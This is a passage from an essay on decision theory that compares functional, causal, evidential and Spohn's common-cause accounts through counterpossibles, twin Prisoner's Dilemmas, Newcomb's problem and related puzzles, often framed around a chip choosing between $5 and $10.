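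Nolan and Berto add impossible worlds to the standard account, so that a counterpossible is true if its "then" clause holds in the nearest impossible worlds where its "if" clause does. This allows the sensible verdict on the $5 but doesn't guarantee it. In one impossible world F returns $5 and the chip gets $5, and in another F returns $5 and the chip gets nothing. Logic can't exclude either world, so the verdict depends entirely on how nearness is measured.

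People have very different intuitions about which world is closest when the supposition is logically impossible. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tries to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines a world without atoms, where nothing has any value. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a recent blog post, lists milder readings of the same supposition, each of which keeps different facts fixed. Addition might be normal except for this one pair of numbers, "1048" might name some other number, or everything to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16.

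The chip must similarly decide whether F would still return $10 tomorrow if it returned $5 today. Schwarz points out that if the answer is no, an agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The chip with the stuck transistor made this kind of mistake, but in that case an actual fault would have connected the two days.

### The same impossibility in the exclusion debate

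Impossible suppositions also arise in the debate over mental causation. Baumgartner objected that nobody can change a decision while keeping its physical base fixed. For a physicalist, then, "if she had decided otherwise with her brain in exactly the same state, her arm would have stayed down" is a counterpossible. If all counterpossibles are true, it is true, and so is the claim that her arm would have gone up. If some are false, we again need a way to decide which impossible worlds are nearest. Someone who thinks that mental states have no effects will say that her arm still goes up in the nearest ones, and an opponent will say that it stays down.

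Bennett's test for overdetermination gives physicalists a reason to side with Williamson. Her argument relies on "if p1 had occurred without a choice of $10, the log would still have read $10" being vacuous when p1 is the chip's complete pattern of voltages. On Nolan's view it might be true and not vacuous, since the wiring leads from p1 to the log entry whatever we call the choice. The test would then count the choice and p1 as overdetermining the entry. If such counterfactuals are vacuous, mental causes avoid the charge of overdetermination, but the designer can't use a theory that makes every counterfactual about taking the $5 true.

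Woodward's answer to Baumgartner was that when we change a decision, we let its physical base change with it. Similarly, in functional decision theory, an agent that imagines a different output of its program lets the output of every copy change as well. Woodward's rule turns an impossible experiment into a possible one, because an engineer can move the chip from p1 to p3, but the rule for programs leaves the experiment impossible, since no engineer can make F return $5 on x.

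### Choosing the output of a program

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. They compare their theory, FDT, with the version of causal decision theory that uses Pearl's interventions. In slightly simplified notation, the two rules are:

```
Causal:      choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), x)
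Functional:  choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))
```

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. P contains the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The causal agent sets a variable for its physical act, while the functional agent sets a variable for what its decision procedure returns, given P, G and x. The functional agent can reason about that variable without knowing its value, and it can refer to itself by quining.

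The two agents also use the observation x differently. The causal agent updates its probabilities on x, while the functional agent uses x to determine which variable to set.

Yudkowsky and Soares first wanted an operator that would take any sentence, including a false mathematical one, and return a description of how things would be if the sentence were true. They could not define one, so they require the graph G to include logical as well as causal connections, and use Pearl's operator on this larger graph.

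The theory is easiest to see at work in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They reason in the same way but sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent again treats the probability p that its twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000p and defecting is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so both twins defect and each gets $1,000.

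On the functional theory, both acts come from the same function, so setting its output sets both:

- If the function returns "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000.
- If it returns "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000.

The agent therefore cooperates. She would still cooperate if the twin acted as she did only 90 percent of the time and the graph represented this correctly, because cooperating would be worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box and taking two boxes are worth the same respective amounts when the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

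Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating here, but FDT takes fewer correlations into account. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will respond by paying him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay.

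Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, so she should pay according to the evidential theory. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Let t be the probability that she has them. If the output of her decision procedure is to pay, she expects to lose 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t), because the letter then comes only when there are no termites. If the output is to refuse, she expects to lose 1,000,000t. Under FDT, she should therefore refuse. When she imagines a different output, the prediction changes, and so does whether the letter arrives, but whether she has termites does not.

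Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theory also requires agents to imagine the impossible. A causal agent facing an exact, deterministic twin imagines defecting while the twin cooperates, but the same program can't return both answers to the same input.

They also describe a case where imagining this leads to a bad choice. Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting there to kill him. For $1, someone offers the man a random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to choose a city would give him an even chance of keeping a life he values at $1,000,000. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so he calculates that he already has at least an even chance of surviving in one of the cities. He declines the coin and dies. He knew that Death would be wherever he went, but he left this out of the scenarios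 he used to compare his options.

### A logical graph and a search for proofs

FDT needs a graph that shows what would change if a program's output changed. Soares and Fallenstein examined how an agent might get one, in a paper on *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of FDT. For two copies of a program A, the graph they want looks like this:

```
            output of A
             /       \
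            v         v
     agent's act   twin's act
             \       /
              v     v
              payoff
```

Nobody knows how to draw such a graph from a description of the world. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in other machines, even if it were written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to account for machines that only sometimes act as it does. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs of their dilemma between two copies (2 each for cooperating, 3 for a lone defector), cooperating is worth 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4. To get these figures, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's act depends on both A's output and a random variable.

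Even with the right nodes, the agent would need a rule for how a change in one affects the others. If A's output changes, the output of the program "do what A does" obviously changes too. It is much less clear what should happen to a program that never mentions A but relies on a rough model of A's behavior.

Their other attempt uses no graph. The world is a program, E, that contains the agent, A, and computes the payoff, so the agent can look for proofs about E. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst, and for each payoff o it goes through the actions. It takes the first action a for which it finds a proof of "if A returns a, then E returns o".

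Against an exact twin, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions brings a payoff of 3, and there is none. It then tries 2 and finds a proof that cooperating brings that payoff, because the twin must cooperate as well, so it cooperates. Like the agent that plays chicken, it doesn't need to be told where it or its twin appears in E.

This method needs a halting oracle, and it fails when the world is random or the relevant facts have no proof. Soares and Fallenstein find a more serious fault when they use it to work out what would have been best for another program. An example is the simplest version of the chip, a program that just returns $10. The search starts with the best payoff, $10. If it tries the $5 first, the system can prove "if the program returns $5, it gets $10", because the program provably does not return $5 and so the "if" clause is false. The method then reports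 that the chip ought to take the $5.

When the agent applies the method to itself, it escapes this error for the reason Benson-Tilsen gave. If the system proved that the agent will not take some action, it could also prove that this action brings the best payoff. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible if the system is sound, or another action that provably brings the best payoff. So either the agent gets the best payoff or no such proof exists. This keeps counterpossibles from misleading the agent, but it doesn't explain what makes a counterpossible true.

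### One program in two bodies

Multiple realizability seems to help FDT. If one program can run on many machines, perhaps an agent that settles what the program does settles it for all of them. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that because a function can have many instances, an agent who imagines her function returning something else imagines every instance changing. They conclude that by controlling the output of her own algorithm, she also controls her twin's, because it is the same algorithm.

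In the debate about mental causation, multiple realizability never implied that changing one agent's state would change another's. A mammal and a mollusk may both be in pain, but relieving the mammal's pain does nothing for the mollusk. If p1 and p2 both realize "picks $10", then one chip could have made the same choice in a different state, but nothing follows about what a second chip chooses. Multiple realizability lets us classify two choices as the same type. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat the agent as intervening on the type rather than on her particular act.

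Copies of a program are more strongly connected than two animals in pain, because mathematics guarantees that the copies agree. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an early essay on a predecessor of FDT, describes calculators on Mars and Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose we know the exact initial state of each but haven't worked out the product. An ordinary causal graph implies that our uncertainty about one display is independent of our uncertainty about the other. Yet once we see 56,088 on Mars, we know that Venus shows the same number. The essay concludes that the graph needs a node for the unknown result of the calculation.

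This is a good argument for including such a node in a model of what we know, but a weaker one for supposing that we could set the node, and it stops applying once we have done the multiplication. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about open conjectures, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't yet know which, whereas the chip has already proved that F returns $10.

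An experiment also could not show that one node controls both machines. Suppose an engineer has two chips that run F, and compares two graphs. In one, each chip's own copy of the code controls only that chip. In the other, the output of F controls both. If she forces one chip into p3, the other still picks $10, and if she installs a new program in both, both choices may change. Both graphs imply these results. To tell the graphs apart, she would have to change what F returns on x without changing F. Baumgartner had the same difficulty with his two diagrams of the mind.

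Schwarz shows how strange it can be to intervene on a type. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure having one would make him miserable, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed. He values existing, so FDT tells him to have the child.

### Spohn's common cause

Wolfgang Spohn, who for decades favored taking both boxes, found a way to recommend one box without any impossible suppositions. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee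 this, it seems you can't form the intention.

Spohn separates the act from the *decision situation*, the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in a decision. If you really decide before midnight, your decision situation causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. You should therefore decide to drink, and then do it without reconsidering. He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way:

```
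        decision situation
           /         \
          v           v
     prediction      act
           \         /
            v       v
              money
```

All the arrows in the full graph are ordinary causal ones, and none runs backwards in time. When we simplify the graph by removing the decision situation, we still have to record that the act and the prediction shared a cause. Spohn adds an arrow from the act to the prediction to represent this missing common cause. With this arrow in place, the usual calculation favours taking one box.

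In Spohn's model, not every correlation between an act and an outcome is a reason for or against the act. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn says that a person who has the desire should smoke, because abstaining would do no good. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he would advise against both the desire and the smoking. A common cause of the act and the outcome matters to the choice only if it is the decision situation itself, rather than an earlier cause of that situation.

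Spohn admits that his account has a weak point. People usually hear about Newcomb's boxes only after the predictor has acted, so they must already have been committed to taking one box without having considered it. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most of us held before anyone asked. Such a prior commitment is a little implausible in people, but less so in a chip, whose program determines its choice before it is presented with any boxes.

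Twins fit the model less well. If two chips got their program from the same file, the file is a common cause of their acts, but it comes before both decision situations, as the gene does. So each chip should apparently defect. Elsewhere Spohn suggests that players' acts may seem to depend on each other because they have a common cause, and he tries to justify cooperation on this basis. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper on the same idea, considers the objection that the players' choices are like interventions and so would have no causes in the model.

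Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't choose a supposition that is possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who picks $5 in this situation". Kocurek develops this point in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* by distinguishing two readings of "My decision algorithm returns $5". It can mean that F, the algorithm I actually have, returns $5, which is impossible. It can also mean that whatever algorithm I have returns $5, which is possible, since I could have had another one. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks the possible reading gives functional decision theory (FDT) the verdicts its supporters want in the standard cases. This reading also suits people, who seldom know their own algorithms. An artificial agent that has read its source code may be certain that it runs F, and would then need the impossible reading.

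Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different function. They objected that it would then have to imagine everyone who predicted the old function making different predictions, which leads back to counterpossibles. This isn't obviously right. If a predictor reads the chip's code, then different code would have led to a different prediction by ordinary causation. If two chips were loaded from one file, a different file would have changed both. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss calculators built independently by humans and by aliens. The objection is stronger for copies like these, which have no common origin and are connected only mathematically.

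The possible reading has its own difficulty, which is Goodman's problem about what to hold fixed, applied to source code. Many programs return $5 on x, including one that always prefers the smaller sum and one that makes a single exception today, so the designer must say which of them the chip would have had.

### Whether two machines run the same program

FDT treats copies of the agent's algorithm differently from everything else, so it needs a fact about what counts as a copy. MacAskill thinks there is no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it has the opposite meaning abroad, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. The physical devices are the same under either interpretation,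 and MacAskill holds that which algorithm they run depends on how we interpret their displays. Whether FDT recommends taking one box or two would then depend on how we interpret the predictor's machinery.

This example may be less damaging than it looks. The foreign display is a fixed function of the ordinary one, so someone who knows what the ordinary calculator will show can work out what the foreign one will show. Likewise, an agent that wants to know how a predictor's answer varies with its own can translate the notation without deciding whether the algorithms are "really" the same.

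MacAskill worries more generally that, on most accounts of computation, very many physical processes run very many algorithms. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then whenever she imagined the algorithm giving a different output, she would have to imagine the economy being different too. Causal abstraction offers a partial defence, because it requires the match to survive interventions, and most accidental matches would not. But we saw that two different causal models can fit the undisturbed behaviour of the same system, so someone still has to decide which interventions count.

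FDT also faces the question of how closely a predictor must resemble the agent. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. He says most methods of prediction are like this, and that FDT then fails to recommend taking one box, the answer that motivated the theory. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT could accept taking both boxes here. MacAskill adds that we can change a crude physical process into a full simulation of the agent by tiny steps, and that FDT's advice must suddenly reverse at one of them.

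Spohn's model avoids the dispute about algorithms because it depends only on whether the agent's decision situation causes the prediction. An engineer can test that by changing the chip's program before the predictor looks at it. The Scots-and-English predictor fails this test, so Spohn too would take both boxes.

In his most vivid objection, MacAskill assumes that FDT has correctly identified a copy. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, while Left is free but contains a visible bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left and there would almost certainly be no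 bomb.

A designer who writes the program before the predictor acts might also favor Left. A program that takes Right always pays $100, while one that takes Left faces a bomb in one of every 10²⁴ cases. Taking Left therefore has the lower expected cost unless being burned to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But these odds don't help someone who already sees the bomb. Schwarz makes a similar point about a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. She might not have been threatened if she were someone who refuses to pay, but she can no longer avoid the threat.

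### Newer proposals

Schwarz also doubted that an agent's beliefs could remain coherent under an impossible supposition. If the chip stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and these imply that F returns $10, it can't coherently be certain that F returns $5. Kocurek answers by distinguishing the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. The agent's "not" may behave oddly within the supposition, but the agent's probabilities can still obey the laws of probability, which the theorist states using the ordinary "not". On this approach, supposing something impossible means considering a different interpretation of the words. Kocurek admits that there are a vast number of interpretations and that context has to determine which are reasonable. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which measures of nearness or which graphs earn them the most in typical situations.

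*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes using the collapse of logic to choose an action. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two makes everything provable, including 0 = 1. An agent could therefore discard every supposition from which everything follows and take the action that remains. The post presents this as speculation that probably won't work, and the five-and-ten problem exposes a flaw in it. If the agent's program returned $5, everything would follow from the supposition that it returned $10, so the agent would discard that supposition, and the method would select whatever the program already did.

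Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes *personal decision theory*, in which agents maximize their counterfactual utility according to their own subjective model of it. To compare theories, Sjölander imagines enforcing each one across a population, perhaps through education, and shows that personal decision theory does best under certain assumptions. Changing how people are educated is possible, so the comparison doesn't involve impossible worlds. But the chip would still need a model of its own counterfactual utility, which is what the designer is trying to supply.

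### FDT on the five tests, and every account on the fifth

FDT passes the first test. It sets the output of the function without conditioning on it, so it never divides by zero, even for an agent that knows what it will do. On the second test, it values the banknotes at $5 and $10 if the graph is right. It also handles the agent that would take the better option only after a cosmic ray, because setting the output doesn't imply that a ray has struck. Its advice about the bomb is harder to call sensible.

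It fails the third test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that inferring the structure of these dependencies from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Until someone solves it, a designer has to draw the dependency graph.

The fourth test gives a mixed result. Unlike agent A's proof, a mistaken graph doesn't make itself true. But suppose the graph wrongly omits the link between twins. They defect, each sees the other defect, and nothing suggests that cooperating would have been better. If an engineer forced one of them to cooperate, the other would still defect, which would seem to confirm the mistaken graph.

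The fifth test asks for the right verdicts when there are copies or predictors, and what is right depends on whether one should cooperate with an exact twin. The earlier accounts differ in what they let vary along with the agent's act:

| Account | What happens to the twin when the agent's act varies | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | It changes too, unless the agent is already certain of its act | Cooperate |
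| Interventions, do(a) | It stays the same | Defect |
| Lewis's small miracle | It stays the same, because the miracle happens in one chip | Defect |
| Dorr's different particles | It usually stays the same, because a fault in one chip doesn't affect the other | Usually defect |
| Kment's rule | It changes too, if the agent is certain that fixed facts determine its act but not which act | Cooperate |
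| List's agential possibility | It may match or not, and no rule says which | None |
| Cartesian frames | It depends on whether the frame counts the twin as part of the agent | Either |
| Playing chicken with proofs | It changes too, because the system can prove that they match | Cooperate |
| Independent random exploration | It usually stays the same during an experiment | Defect |
| Spohn's common cause | It changes only if the two share a decision situation | Disputed |
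| FDT | It changes too, because the same function produces both acts | Cooperate |

A causal decision theorist would count the rows marked "defect" as successes. The table leaves out difference-making, because its result depends on which worlds are nearest, and Ismael's account, because it has no rule for scoring acts.

Schwarz suggests getting agents to cooperate by changing what they want. Suppose each twin cares as much about the other's money as about her own. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the twins together get $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if one does and $2,000 if neither does. A causal agent holds the twin's act fixed. Whether the twin cooperates or defects, cooperating raises the total by $999,000, so the agent cooperates without supposing anything impossible. Changing what the agent wants doesn't help with a predictor whose winnings don't depend on the agent,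 and Schwarz accepts that such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. He thinks situations like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours. That may be true of people, but anyone with a copy of a program's code can put the program in a situation like that.
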